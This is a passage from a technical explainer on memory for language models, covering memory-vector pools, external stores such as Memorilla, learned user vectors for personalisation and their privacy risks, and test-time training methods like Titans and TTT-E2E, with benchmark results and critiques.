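In a pool of eight vectors where each update writes two, an average of 1.5 of a passage's two vectors remain after one more update, 1.13 after two and 0.63 after four. In MemoryLLM, $K/N$ is 1/30, so 51% of a passage's vectors remain after 20 updates, 36% after 30 and 3% after 100. If each update stores 512 tokens, as in M+, about half of a passage's vectors are gone after about 10,000 more tokens.

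Deletion doesn't depend on importance, so an instruction never to touch the production database fades as fast as a remark about the weather. Wang and colleagues also tried blending old vectors with new ones, but this damaged both, and the model couldn't fully recover even the passage it had just stored.

To measure forgetting, the researchers stored a passage, then unrelated passages, and then asked the model about the first. Immediately after storage, the model answered 46% of questions correctly on Natural Questions and 39% on SQuAD. After 20 updates it still did better than if it had never read the passage, but accuracy had fallen faster than the formula predicts. An exact answer may need several vectors, so losing half of them can eliminate more than half of the correct answers. Writing fewer vectors per passage would slow the forgetting, but with 128 instead of 256, accuracy immediately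 after storage was only 34% on Natural Questions and 25% on SQuAD.

After 650,000 updates to the pool over three days, MemoryLLM answered questions about the latest passage as well as it had at the start. Writing to the pool can disturb other knowledge, though. Wang and colleagues got MemoryLLM to adopt 98.5% of the deliberately false statements in the CounterFactual test, but its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 82.1% to 57.0%.

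### Keeping the vectors that the pool drops

M+ applies this design to Llama 3.1 8B and moves the dropped vectors to a long-term store instead of deleting them. The store holds up to 150,000 vectors per layer and can sit in the computer's main memory. Two small networks search it. One, $f_k$, turns each stored vector into a short key, and the other, $f_q$, turns the model's current hidden states $h$ into a query. Training minimises

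$$-\log\langle f_q(h),f_k(\theta_+)\rangle-\log\big(1-\langle f_q(h),f_k(\theta_-)\rangle\big)$$

where $\theta_+$ are vectors from earlier parts of the same document and $\theta_-$ are vectors that were already in the pool. The two terms push the scores of related vectors up and those of unrelated vectors down. In each layer, the model then reads the 2,560 stored vectors with the highest scores, in order of age, together with the 10,240 in its pool.

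With this store, the model could recall facts from more than 160,000 tokens back, compared with less than 20,000 for MemoryLLM. The networks' learned search found about 30% of the 256 vectors that came from the relevant passage, whereas choosing at random would have found 3%.

M+ takes as much storage as an ordinary KV cache, although Wang and colleagues list efficient compression among the advantages of latent memory. For every 512 tokens, it writes 256 vectors of 4,096 numbers in each of 32 layers. At 16 bits per number, that is about 67 megabytes, exactly as much as the full KV cache of the same tokens in Llama 3.1 8B. M+ does reduce attention computation, because the model reads at most 12,800 memory vectors per layer however long the history gets.

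M+ also did worse than its base model, Llama 3.1 8B, when the text was short enough for the base model to read. On HotpotQA, with up to 16,000 tokens of text, M+ scored 38.6 and Llama scored 44.7. On MuSiQue, the scores were 24.6 and 32.0. Both tests require combining facts from several passages, which a memory pool is supposed to do well. One likely reason for the lower scores is that M+ processes each piece of text using only the newest memory vectors, so it can't connect the piece directly to everything before it.

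### Learned gates and triggers

Kang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LM2*, replaced random deletion with learned gates. Their model has a bank of 2,048 memory slots in each of its 16 layers, and the input tokens read the bank through attention. The bank $M_t$ then changes according to

$$M_{t+1}=g_{\text{in}}\cdot\tanh(E_{\text{mem}})+g_{\text{forget}}\cdot M_t$$

where $E_{\text{mem}}$ is what the tokens read from the bank. The gates $g_{\text{in}}$ and $g_{\text{forget}}$, with values between 0 and 1, control how much to write and how much to keep. An output gate controls how much of the memory reaches the next layer.

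Kang and colleagues trained LM2 from scratch and compared it with an ordinary transformer that had the same number of parameters and the same training data. The memory module clearly improved the model. On BABILong, which hides simple facts in long texts, LM2 scored 78.3% and the ordinary model 50.6% at 1,000 tokens. At 8,000 tokens and above, where a memory is most needed, LM2's lead shrank, with scores of 39.9% and 31.2%, while the Recurrent Memory Transformer scored 35.5%. LM2 also scored 5% higher than the ordinary model on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

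*MemGen* (Zhang, Fu and Yan, 2025) adds memory to a frozen model while it is reasoning. At each punctuation mark, a LoRA adapter called the trigger decides whether the model needs help. If so, a second adapter, the weaver, reads the model's hidden states and writes two to eight vectors for the model to attend to. MemGen stores experience in the weaver's weights, so it has no separate entry for each event. The weaver would need more training to learn that the staging server is on port 8443, or a text search would have to supply that fact.

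The table gives success rates for Qwen3-8B on household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld), trivia questions and programming problems. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that scores several attempts at a task against one another. ExpeL is a text memory that stores lessons from past attempts.

| Method | ALFWorld | TriviaQA | KodCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory or training | 58.9% | 52.2% | 49.1% |
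| ExpeL | 79.0% | 65.5% | 57.2% |
| GRPO on the model itself | 85.6% | 76.2% | 73.4% |
| MemGen, trained with GRPO | 90.6% | 80.7% | 76.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from training on the benchmarks' own training data, since MemGen beats ordinary GRPO by only three to five points. A better argument for the separate weaver is that it forgets less. Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four subjects in turn, ending with programming. The model then scored 24.1% on school mathematics with ordinary fine-tuning and 53.7% with MemGen, while the two methods scored nearly the same on programming. MemGen also combines well with text memory. On ALFWorld, a smaller model succeeded 36.2% of the time with ExpeL, 63.6% with MemGen and 75.9% with both.

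### Memorilla's store outside the model

The vectors in MemoryLLM and M+ are useful only to the model that wrote them. Memorilla, published in October 2026, keeps its store outside the language model and trains only a module that connects the two.

A frozen embedding model encodes each document once, as a vector of 2,560 numbers. A document can be a conversation, a paragraph or a single fact. With $N$ documents, the store is a matrix with one row for each:

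$$Z=[f(d_1),\dots,f(d_N)]\in\mathbb{R}^{N\times 2560}$$

These are the same vectors that an ordinary similarity search would use. The system can add or delete a document by adding or deleting its row. Two hundred conversations take about 1 megabyte, compared with 6.9 gibibytes for their KV cache in Qwen3-8B.

When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector $z_q$. The module starts from 16 learned vectors, called slots, which are the same for every question. In the matrix $Q_0$, each row is a slot, and the slots first take in the question:

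$$Q_c=\text{LayerNorm}\big(Q_0+\text{CrossAttn}(Q_0,z_q,z_q)\big)$$

Cross-attention is ordinary attention in which the queries come from one source, here the slots, and the keys and values from another. LayerNorm rescales the result. The question is a single vector, so every slot receives the same addition, and the slots stay different only because they started out different.

The slots then read the store in two rounds. Starting from $R_0=Q_c$, each round $\ell$ computes

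$$\tilde R_\ell=R_{\ell-1}+\text{CrossAttn}\big(\text{LayerNorm}(R_{\ell-1}),\bar Z,\bar Z\big)$$

$$R_\ell=\tilde R_\ell+\text{FFN}\big(\text{LayerNorm}(\tilde R_\ell)\big)$$

where $\bar Z$ is the rescaled store and FFN is a small feed-forward network. Suppose a user asks whether they can deploy to staging from the office. One slot might give a weight of 0.5 to the note about port 8443, 0.4 to the note about the firewall and 0.1 to everything else. Its output would then mix both notes, whereas a search that returned only the closest passage would miss one. The mixture can't contain more than the document vectors do, however, and the embedding model was built for search, not for preserving digits.

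A last matrix converts the slots to the input size of the language model, here a frozen Qwen3-8B:

$$M=\text{LayerNorm}(R_2)\,W_{\text{proj}},\qquad X=[m_1,\dots,m_{16};\,P_q]$$

The rows of $M$ are the 16 output vectors $m_1,\dots,m_{16}$, and $P_q$ is the question as ordinary token embeddings. The model reads $X$ like any other input. Training adjusts the module's 194 million weights so that the model gives a high probability to the correct answer $y$:

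$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid y_{<i},X)$$

The module first learned to reproduce the content of Wikipedia passages from nearly two million examples. It then trained on ten general datasets and finally on the training splits of all eight evaluation benchmarks.

### Results on eight benchmarks

The table compares Memorilla with the same language model reading the full text and with the best of the other methods. MemoRAG has a model read the whole collection and suggest what to search for. xRAG turns the single closest passage into one vector, and LLMLingua-2 shortens text by deleting words. The figures for NarrativeQA and the two LaMP tasks are ROUGE-L scores, which measure word overlap with a reference answer. The other figures are percentages of correct answers.

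| Benchmark and task | Tokens in full text | Memorilla | Full text | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactKG: check a claim against a database of facts | 1,727 | 84.33 | 80.43 | 80.38 (MemoRAG) |
| PersonaMem-v2: infer a user's preferences | 31,587 | 44.60 | 27.92 | 30.90 (xRAG) |
| PersonalizationV4: combine facts about a user | 50,455 | 66.65 | 59.12 | 67.88 (MemoRAG) |
| TriviaQA: answer trivia questions | 11,888 | 57.00 | 52.60 | 56.60 (MemoRAG) |
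| NarrativeQA: answer questions on books and scripts | 67,385 | 19.31 | 17.99 | 20.51 (MemoRAG) |
| PubMedQA: infer a medical study's conclusion | 324 | 59.00 | 67.00 | 69.00 (LLMLingua-2) |
| LaMP-4: write a headline in an author's style | 7,580 | 18.15 | 14.21 | 16.10 (xRAG) |
| LaMP-7: rewrite a tweet in a user's style | 459 | 48.37 | 43.71 | 46.84 (xRAG) |

Memorilla impressively beats the model reading the full text on seven benchmarks using only 16 vectors. Most of its lead over MemoRAG in average score comes from PersonaMem-v2, on which its module had extra training. Memorilla averages 49.7 and MemoRAG 47.5, but without that benchmark the averages are 50.4 and 50.2. On PubMedQA, the source was so short that compressing it gained almost nothing, and Memorilla got eight fewer of the 100 questions right than the model reading the full text.

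The more serious problem is that Memorilla's module was trained on these tasks, whereas the language models reading text were not. A trained module can learn what kind of answer a benchmark expects, or which claims tend to be true, without using the documents. An experiment on FactKG suggests that this happened. One variant of the module, paired with a smaller language model, could read the documents but not the question. It scored 78.7%, and replacing every document vector with random noise made no difference. The 8-billion-parameter model, which had no training on the task, scored only slightly higher, 80.43%, with all the evidence as text. The normal design scored 82.6% with the smaller model and lost 5.9 points when noise replaced the documents, so it did use them. But Memorilla's lead over text, 84.33% to 80.43%, may come partly from training, so it doesn't show that vectors preserve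 evidence better.

Two other comparisons are fairer to Memorilla. xRAG was also trained on each benchmark and scored lower than Memorilla on all eight, but it reads only one passage. Adapters trained on the same tasks without documents also scored lower on all eight, but they used the smaller language model.

Memorilla's results by question type fit the case for pools. On NarrativeQA, it beat a text search returning 50 passages by 4.9 ROUGE-L points on "why" questions and 7.0 on "how" questions. The text search won by 3.5 points on "who" questions and 2.9 on "which" questions. A name is usually in one place, where a search can find it word for word, while the evidence for a motive may be spread through the whole book. Answer lengths also differ between these question types, which could account for some of the gap.

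On FactKG, accuracy with the 50-passage search fell from 78.7% for claims that depend on one fact to 51.8% for claims that combine four, while Memorilla stayed between 80% and 89%. Memorilla alone was right on 15.9% of the claims and the search alone on 10.0%, so a system that used both could do better than either. Many of the PersonalizationV4 questions that both methods got wrong required linking facts from different conversations, so the pool hasn't solved that problem either.

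### Speed, and a test in a game

With 512 documents of 250 tokens each, Memorilla answered in 0.74 seconds on one H100 GPU, while the same model reading the full text took 19.9 seconds. Encoding the documents took another 2.6 seconds, but this is done only once. With a single document, both methods took about three-quarters of a second. The full-text model processed all 128,000 tokens again for each question, so saving its KV cache would remove much of the difference when several questions concern the same documents.

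In the TextWorld games, adding Memorilla's vectors to the agent's full text history raised the average success rate from 18.6% to 24.2%. Of the 40 test games, ten of which were repeats, the agent won 15 at least once with the vectors and 10 without them. The agent had only 4,096 tokens for its history and ran out of space in 71% of attempts without Memorilla and 58% with it, so a larger context window might have helped the text-only agent too.

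## The case for storing a user as a vector

Supporters of user vectors argue that a person's tastes and habits show up in thousands of small actions and that no written profile captures them. Someone who has rated 2,000 films on a streaming service, for example, would struggle to describe in a paragraph the taste those ratings reveal. Supporters want to learn one or more vectors from such actions and have the model read them whenever it answers that person. In *LLMs + Persona-Plug = Personalized LLMs*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) consider text search too selective, as supporters of memory pools do, because a person's style runs through everything they have written.

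### Learning from clicks and ratings

User-LLM, a Google design (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2024), treats a person's activity as a separate kind of input, much as other models treat images. Each event, such as watching a film, becomes a few ID numbers for the title, genre and rating. A small transformer reads the last 50 events and produces one vector per event.

The researchers first train the small transformer to predict each event from the ones before it, which requires no labelled data. They then connect it to a language model and train the two together on tasks such as writing the user's next review. The language model's hidden states for the text read the user's vectors through cross-attention, as Memorilla's slots read its store.

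Ning and colleagues compared User-LLM with the same language model fine-tuned on the history as text. User-LLM did better on six of eight tasks, tied on one and lost on one. The largest gain was in naming a user's favourite category of business on Google reviews, where accuracy rose from 74.1% to 86.2%. That is weak evidence of deep understanding, since "favourite" meant the most frequent category in the history, which an ordinary program could find by counting. The review-writing results are better evidence. On Amazon reviews, word overlap with the user's actual review rose from 22.8 to 26.4.

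User-LLM also saves a lot of input. A history of 200 films took 2,500 tokens as text and 32 as vectors.

### Soft prompts and personal adapters

*PERSOMA* (Hebert, Sayana and colleagues, 2024), also from Google, turns each film's title, description and rating into a soft prompt, another name for a compressed token. It is trained to predict which genres the user likes and dislikes. With a user's ten most recent films, PERSOMA had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.316, compared with 0.335 for a model fine-tuned on text. With 50 films, PERSOMA reached 0.569, while the text version needed about 16,000 tokens, too many for the small model's context window. PERSOMA's advantage therefore came from fitting in more films, and a current model could read all 50 as text.

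Persona-Plug works with things the user has written. A frozen encoder turns each past text into a vector $h_i$, and a second encoder turns the current request into a vector $x$. The system then combines the whole history into one input vector, $P$:

$$w_i=\frac{\exp(x\cdot h_i)}{\sum_k\exp(x\cdot h_k)},\qquad P=\sum_i w_i\,\text{Proj}(h_i)$$

Here $\text{Proj}$ is a small network that converts the vectors to the language model's input space. The language model stays frozen. Training adjusts the request encoder, the projector and one instruction vector so that the model predicts the words the user wrote. Because the weights $w_i$ depend on the request, the system has to keep a vector for every past text instead of storing $P$ once and reusing it.

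A third option is to give each person a LoRA adapter. *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (Tan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) trains a shared model on other people's data, then trains a separate adapter on each user's own history. Liu and colleagues cite estimates that adapters for all the users in one benchmark would take 10,000 GPU-hours and 18 terabytes of storage, compared with about 100 hours and 150 gigabytes for Persona-Plug.

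Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, reduce the cost by sharing the adapter too. Their method, LatentPersonal, places a short user vector $z_u$ between the two LoRA matrices:

$$\Delta W_u=B\,\text{diag}(z_u)\,A$$

All users share $A$ and $B$, and each number in $z_u$ strengthens or weakens one direction of change to the model. An encoder produces $z_u$ from a few examples of the user's conversations. Training adjusts the encoder so that the adapted model better predicts other answers for the same user.

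| Design | Shared by all users | Kept for each person |
|---|---|---|
| User-LLM | Activity encoder, cross-attention, language model | Vectors for recent events |
| PERSOMA | Text encoder, soft-prompt network, language model | One vector per item, or 20 in total |
| Persona-Plug | Two encoders, projector, language model | One vector per past text |
| Personal adapter | Language model | A full LoRA adapter |
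| LatentPersonal | Encoder, LoRA matrices, language model | One short vector |

### Vectors against profiles and retrieved examples

The usual test is LaMP (Language Model Personalization), a benchmark that gives the model a user's past texts or choices and a new task. Six of its seven tasks are public. *Reflective Personalization Optimization* (2025) explains that in the version split by time, models train on people's early histories and are tested on their later ones. The table gives Liu and colleagues' results with an 11-billion-parameter model.

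| LaMP task | No personalisation | Personal adapter | Best retrieval method | Persona-Plug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the paper an author cited (accuracy) | 50.2% | 50.6% | 67.2% | 70.0% |
| Tag a film (accuracy) | 35.9% | 36.0% | 43.0% | 55.9% |
| Predict a star rating (average error, lower is better) | 0.308 | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.242 |
| Write a headline (word overlap) | 0.176 | 0.178 | 0.203 | 0.211 |
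| Write an academic title (word overlap) | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.483 | 0.487 |
| Paraphrase a tweet (word overlap) | 0.449 | 0.449 | 0.461 | 0.537 |

Persona-Plug came first on every task but, like Memorilla, it had the advantage of training on the benchmark. Its large lead on tweets may come more from learning the task than from learning about the user. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, a smaller model trained on other people's tweets, with no information about the user, scored 0.527. The test users and models differ, so the comparison is rough.

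Personal adapters barely helped in this table, probably because most LaMP users have short histories. Tan and colleagues chose the 100 most active users and got better results, but an adapter alone still beat the best text method on only two of seven tasks. On the citation task, a written profile scored 75.6%, retrieved examples 69.1% and the adapter 68.3%. Combining an adapter with text gave the best score on every task. Adding one retrieved example also improved Persona-Plug's results on five of six tasks.

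Chen and colleagues used newer benchmarks, in which an assistant has to adapt to a user after a few exchanges. The scores below rate how well an answer's content suits the user. "Text" means an unmodified model reads the examples in its context.

| Benchmark | Text, 1 example | Persona-Plug, 1 | LatentPersonal, 1 | Text, 8 examples | Persona-Plug, 8 | LatentPersonal, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
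| HiCUPID | 3.85 | 5.15 | 5.95 | 5.52 | 5.95 | 6.24 |
| PRISM | 4.11 | 4.11 | 4.28 | 5.84 | 5.54 | 5.79 |
| PersonaMem | 4.87 | 5.17 | 6.14 | 6.39 | 5.88 | 6.42 |
| PIR | 4.19 | 3.96 | 4.38 | 6.51 | 6.56 | 6.58 |

With one example, the trained methods clearly outperformed plain text on two benchmarks. With eight, plain text roughly matched LatentPersonal on three of the four. This counts against the argument that vectors matter most when there is a long history, although eight examples are still very few. Plain text still scored much lower on word overlap with the reference answers on three benchmarks, perhaps because the trained methods had learned how those answers are usually phrased.

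The strongest recent result for vectors comes from *Personality Latents* (Cho and Cheong, 2026), which learns 128 numbers for each person by adjusting them until a frozen model assigns a higher probability to that person's posts. The model then answered interview questions as each of 120 people who had stated their Myers–Briggs personality type, and a classifier trained on real posts guessed the type from the answers. The score was 0.782 with the vectors, 0.656 with five of the person's posts in the context, and 0.578 with a written summary of ten posts, where 0.5 is chance. However, the vectors drew on more posts than either text method, and a model with only three billion parameters wrote the summaries. On two other sets of people, with labels from the better-supported Big Five test, every method did poorly and the vectors had no consistent lead.

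Vectors seem to do best at style, ranking and general taste, but they are much weaker on specifics. *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* (2025) shows the difference in an experiment on book reviews, where vectors of a user's history left word overlap almost unchanged, at 0.291, and adding retrieved text raised it to 0.372. None of LaMP's public tasks asks about a stated fact, such as an allergy, so a good LaMP score doesn't show that a vector would preserve one.

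### A user turns vegetarian

Suppose a user has saved 300 recipes, 240 of them with meat, and tells her assistant that she has become vegetarian. With a written profile, the assistant replaces "loves barbecue" with "vegetarian" and the change applies to the next request. The profile can become wrong again if the system later rewrites it from the same 300 recipes.

Meat recipes still make up 80% of a vector that averages her recipes equally. She would have to save another 180 vegetarian recipes to bring that down to half, which would take more than a year at three a week. With User-LLM's window of 50 events, the last meat recipe would drop out after about 17 weeks, though the encoder reads events in order and could learn to give recent ones more weight before then. Persona-Plug weights recipes by similarity to the request, not date, so a question about a summer barbecue would give the old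 rib recipes the most weight. Deleting all 240 meat recipes would fix this, but it would also remove the evidence that she likes chilli and cooks in under half an hour.

A personal adapter needs more training. In *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues call this impractical for real-time updates. Their alternative, Profile-to-PEFT, trains one network to generate a user's adapter directly from an encoded profile. Generating an adapter took about 0.05 seconds in Chen and colleagues' tests. If the profile is text, the user can edit a sentence and the system can generate a new adapter, which combines the two approaches quite well.

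Tan, Zeng and colleagues removed the past items most similar to the new request and found that personal adapters lost less accuracy than retrieval did. They report this as coping with "behavior shift", but the test shows only that an adapter can handle an unfamiliar request from someone whose tastes have not changed. They leave conflicts between old and new interests to future work.

Such changes are common. *MEMOIR* (2026) found substantial change even among the quarter of users whose preferences drifted least. It argues that a single written summary misses these changes just as a fixed vector does. An undated profile that says "likes steak and vegetarian food", for example, wouldn't help this user either. *MEMOIR* encodes each period of a user's history separately.

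### What a vector reveals, and what a person can see

Liu and colleagues say Persona-Plug can protect privacy, because users could compute their vectors at home and never upload the text. But the vectors still reveal a good deal. Cho and Cheong used no personality labels in training, yet a simple linear classifier could predict all four Myers–Briggs traits from the stored vectors better than chance, with scores from 0.644 to 0.741. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) studied recommender systems and found that someone who obtains the vectors of items can often work out which items they stand for, which can help identify the user. Someone who obtained the vectors for 300 recipes might therefore be able to recover much of the recipe list.

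An assistant can also leak private information from a written profile without quoting it. *InferPriv* (2026) tested five models that wrote routine messages for a user whose profile they had. Recipients could infer private attributes from the messages 16.8 percentage points more often, on average, than the messages stated them. Instructions to protect privacy reduced the leaks but didn't stop them. A vector that carries the same information could presumably cause the same leaks.

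A user can read a text profile and delete a line such as "probably has diabetes", but she has no way of knowing if a vector encodes the same guess from her shopping. A company can't simply label the numbers either. Cho and Cheong found that none of the ten main directions in which their vectors varied corresponded reliably to a Myers–Briggs trait. *PrefReward* (2026) offers a compromise, a matrix of named dimensions, such as a style or tone, that a user could see on a screen. But it can only hold preferences that someone thought to name, a limitation that supporters of learned vectors wanted to avoid.

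This is probably one reason consumer assistants such as ChatGPT show saved memories as sentences. A user can check "is vegetarian" at a glance. The same product could also use learned vectors that users don't see.

The published tests of User-LLM, PERSOMA and Persona-Plug all used recorded data, so they don't show how people would react to an assistant that remembers them as a vector. Such an assistant may be easiest to introduce in a service that already computes user vectors for its recommendations. *Embedding‑to‑Prefix* describes how to convert an existing user vector into a single soft token for a frozen language model. The service could use the vector to rank films or recipes and keep a short written profile for facts like "vegetarian". The profile would override the vector when the two disagree.

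## The case for a memory that trains while it reads

People soon forget the wording of a lecture, but what they understood from it can help them for years. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) want language models to remember long texts the same way. During its original training, a model compresses a vast amount of text into its weights by learning to predict the next token. They propose that it keep doing this with what it reads later, such as a user's code or an agent's transcript. In this method, called test-time training, the model takes gradient steps on its input, and the changed weights become its memory of that input.

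The main attraction is that a network of fixed size does the same amount of computation for every token. With full attention, the 100,000th token takes far more computation than the 100th, because the model compares it with many more keys. Tandon and colleagues accept that a fixed-size network will lose details. They also argue that a model with fixed weights has to handle every text it might be given, which limits how well it can handle any one of them, while a model that keeps training only has to handle the current text well.

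### Teaching a network to return a value

Most designs of this kind add a small network, called a neural memory, that does part of the KV cache's job. A cache stores every key and value separately. The network $M$ instead learns to return the value $v$ when it receives the key $k$, by reducing the loss

$$\ell(M;k,v)=\lVert M(k)-v\rVert^2$$

Researchers call this key-value binding. In the basic form, the network takes one gradient step for each token, using that token's key $k$ and value $v$. To read the memory, the model passes a query through the network without updating the network's weights. A query close to $k$ should return something close to $v$.

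Suppose keys and values have only two numbers each, and $M$ is a 2 × 2 matrix of zeros. The first token has the key (1, 0) and the value (5, 10). The matrix returns (0, 0), so the loss is 5² + 10² = 125. The gradient is $2(Mk-v)k^{\top}$, and a step with a learning rate of 0.5 gives

$$M\leftarrow M+(v-Mk)k^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}5\\10\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5&0\\10&0\end{pmatrix}$$

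The matrix now returns exactly (5, 10) for the key (1, 0).

The next token has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value (8, 1). This key overlaps with the first, so the matrix already returns (3, 6) for it. The error is (5, −5), and the same update gives

$$M\leftarrow\begin{pmatrix}5&0\\10&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}5\\-5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}8&4\\7&-4\end{pmatrix}$$

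The matrix returns the correct value, (8, 1), for the new key, but storing the second pair has changed the result for the first key from (5, 10) to (8, 7). A second key of (0, 1), at a right angle to the first, would have left that result unchanged. A KV cache avoids the problem by keeping both pairs, but it grows with every token.

Overwriting can also be useful. If a later token has the key (1, 0) and a new value, one update completely replaces the old value. So a neural memory could correct the staging server's port number when a user gives the new one, as long as the model computes nearly the same key both times.

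### Titans

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025), which Google researchers published in January, is a popular design based on key-value binding. It starts from the observation that people remember surprising events better than expected ones, and it measures surprise by the gradient of the loss. When the network already returns the right value for a key, the gradient is zero and the memory doesn't change, but when the returned value is far off, both the gradient and the update are large.

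The memory is a small feed-forward network, and its weights $M_t$ change after each token $x_t$ according to

$$S_t=\eta_t S_{t-1}-\theta_t\,g_t$$

$$M_t=(1-\alpha_t)M_{t-1}+S_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss on the current token, and $\theta_t$ sets how strongly this surprise counts. The momentum term $\eta_t S_{t-1}$ carries over part of the previous update. Behrouz and colleagues added it because the gradient can become very small after a few surprising tokens, so the memory might miss important information in the tokens that follow. With $\eta=0.9$, a token's update is still being added ten tokens later at about 35% of its original size. But the equation fits their reasoning only loosely, because momentum repeats the update for the surprising token and gives no extra weight to the tokens after it. The model could instead learn to raise $\theta_t$ for those later tokens.

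The forgetting gate $\alpha_t$ shrinks the old weights to make room for new information. A value of 0 keeps everything, and 1 clears the memory. If the gate stayed at 0.001, about 37% of what the memory held would remain after 1,000 tokens and almost nothing after 10,000, so the model has to learn when to keep it even closer to zero. This is better than MemoryLLM's random deletion because how much is forgotten can depend on the text. But the gate shrinks all the weights together, so it can't remove one outdated fact without weakening the rest.

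The model learns in two loops. The outer loop is ordinary training, which happens before anyone uses the model and teaches it to compute keys, values and queries, and to set $\theta_t$, $\eta_t$ and $\alpha_t$ for each token. The inner loop runs while the model reads a user's text and updates only the memory network.

Because the memory is lossy, Titans combines it with ordinary attention over a limited stretch of text. Behrouz and colleagues tried three ways of doing this.

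| Variant | How the memory and attention work together |
|---|---|
| Memory as a context | The model reads the text in segments. Each segment queries the memory, and the results go in front of the segment as extra vectors. Attention reads both, and its output updates the memory. |
| Memory as a gate | The memory and a sliding window of attention process the text side by side, and a gate combines their outputs. |
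| Memory as a layer | The text passes through the memory first, and attention then works on the memory's output. |

The context variant has an advantage for long texts because attention can ignore what the memory returns and filter what goes into it. Behrouz and colleagues consider the layer variant more limited because its memory and attention can't complement each other as well. They report that their models outperform transformers with the same context window, but the largest had only 760 million parameters and was trained on 30 billion tokens.

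### ATLAS and Hope

Titans computes each new gradient from the current token alone, which is how the second pair in the example came to damage the first. Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, have the memory fit the last $c$ tokens together:

$$\min_M\sum_{i=t-c+1}^{t}\gamma_i\,\lVert M(\phi(k_i))-v_i\rVert^2$$

The weights $\gamma_i$ let the model ignore irrelevant tokens in this window. In the two-dimensional example, a window of two tokens would include both pairs, and one matrix does satisfy both:

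$$M=\begin{pmatrix}5&6.25\\10&-6.25\end{pmatrix}$$

Repeated gradient steps on the combined loss would move towards it.

ATLAS also expands each key with the function $\phi$, which adds products of the key's numbers. A key $(x,y)$ might become $(1,x,y,x^2,xy,y^2)$. A matrix can store exactly only as many unrelated pairs as each key has numbers, so in this example the expansion raises the limit from two pairs to six without lengthening the original keys. Finally, ATLAS replaces plain gradient descent with Muon, an optimiser that approximately accounts for the curvature of the loss.

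*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) focuses on how often each part of a model should learn. In a transformer, attention takes in each new token immediately, while the feed-forward networks never change after training. The paper's model, Hope, has a chain of feed-forward networks that update at different rates. One might update every 500 tokens and another every 50,000. When a fast network overwrites something, a slower one may still hold it. Hope also contains a version of Titans that changes its own rules for computing keys, values and step sizes as it reads. In the original Titans, these rules are fixed after training.

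### Predicting the next token instead

A network can be good at returning stored values without helping the model predict text. Tandon and colleagues therefore drop key-value binding in their method, TTT-E2E, and train on next-token prediction loss, which is what matters for a language model. The text goes through the whole model, and the gradient comes back from its final output.

Suppose the model reads a document of 4,000 tokens. It predicts the first 1,000 with its starting weights $W_0$, takes one gradient step on its errors to get $W_1$, predicts the next 1,000 with those, and so on. This is the inner loop. For batch $i$ of $b$ tokens, it computes

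$$W_i=W_{i-1}-\eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{t\in\text{batch }i}\nabla\ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

where $\ell_t$ is the loss on token $t$ and $\eta$ is now the learning rate. A text of 128,000 tokens takes 128 steps.

Ordinary training produces weights that work well if nobody changes them, which are not necessarily weights that improve quickly with a few updates. The outer loop deals with this by meta-learning, or learning to learn. It treats each training document as if a user had just supplied it, runs the inner loop, and adjusts the starting weights to lower the average loss along the way:

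$$\min_{W_0}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T/b}\ \sum_{t\in\text{batch }i}\ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the document. Training $W_0$ requires computing how it affects every later update, which means computing gradients of gradients. Tandon and colleagues removed attention from a tiny model, so that its changing weights were its only memory of earlier tokens. The updates barely helped with ordinary starting weights, but with meta-learned ones the model predicted text almost as well as one with full attention, though only over 128 tokens.

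The full-sized models keep some attention because the weights contain nothing about a batch until the model has finished reading it. Batches are 1,000 tokens long, and a sliding attention window covers the last 8,000 tokens. The model can therefore attend directly to recent text and depends on the updated weights for anything older.

TTT-E2E updates only the feed-forward networks in the last quarter of the model's blocks, where each block is an attention layer and its feed-forward network. In a 24-block model, updating one or three blocks stored too little for the model to keep up with full attention on long texts. Updating six was enough, and updating twelve gave about the same result. Each updated block also has a second feed-forward network that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in its original training.

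Changing the loss function improved the model's predictions. On texts of 8,000 tokens, a model with 760 million parameters had a loss of 2.827 with no test-time training, 2.818 with key-value binding and 2.805 with TTT-E2E. Compared with no test-time training, key-value binding reduced perplexity by about 1% and TTT-E2E by about 2%.

### Loss and speed up to 128,000 tokens

The main experiment used models with 3 billion parameters trained on 164 billion tokens. Tandon and colleagues first trained them on texts of 8,000 tokens, then fine-tuned a separate version on books for each length up to 128,000. TTT-E2E's loss was lower than full attention's by about the same amount at every length. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, two recurrent designs, fell further behind full attention as the texts got longer, and so did a model that used key-value binding. That model was built much like Titans, which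 Tandon and colleagues did not test.

The model that compresses its context beats one that can see all of it, which is surprising. Most of the advantage comes from tokens early in the text, and it exists even in the first 1,000, before the model has made any update. Tandon and colleagues attribute this to the compressing model's different starting weights, which only have to suit the current batch. Near the end of a long text, the two models predict about equally well.

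*Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) cites the same fact as a weakness of TTT-E2E. Over the first 8,000 tokens, the gap between TTT-E2E and an ordinary transformer stays roughly constant, so the model doesn't seem to gain more as it reads more. With the paper's own method, which takes several update steps in a "sleep" phase, the gap grows. This is a fair criticism of TTT-E2E as a way of learning quickly from a short text.

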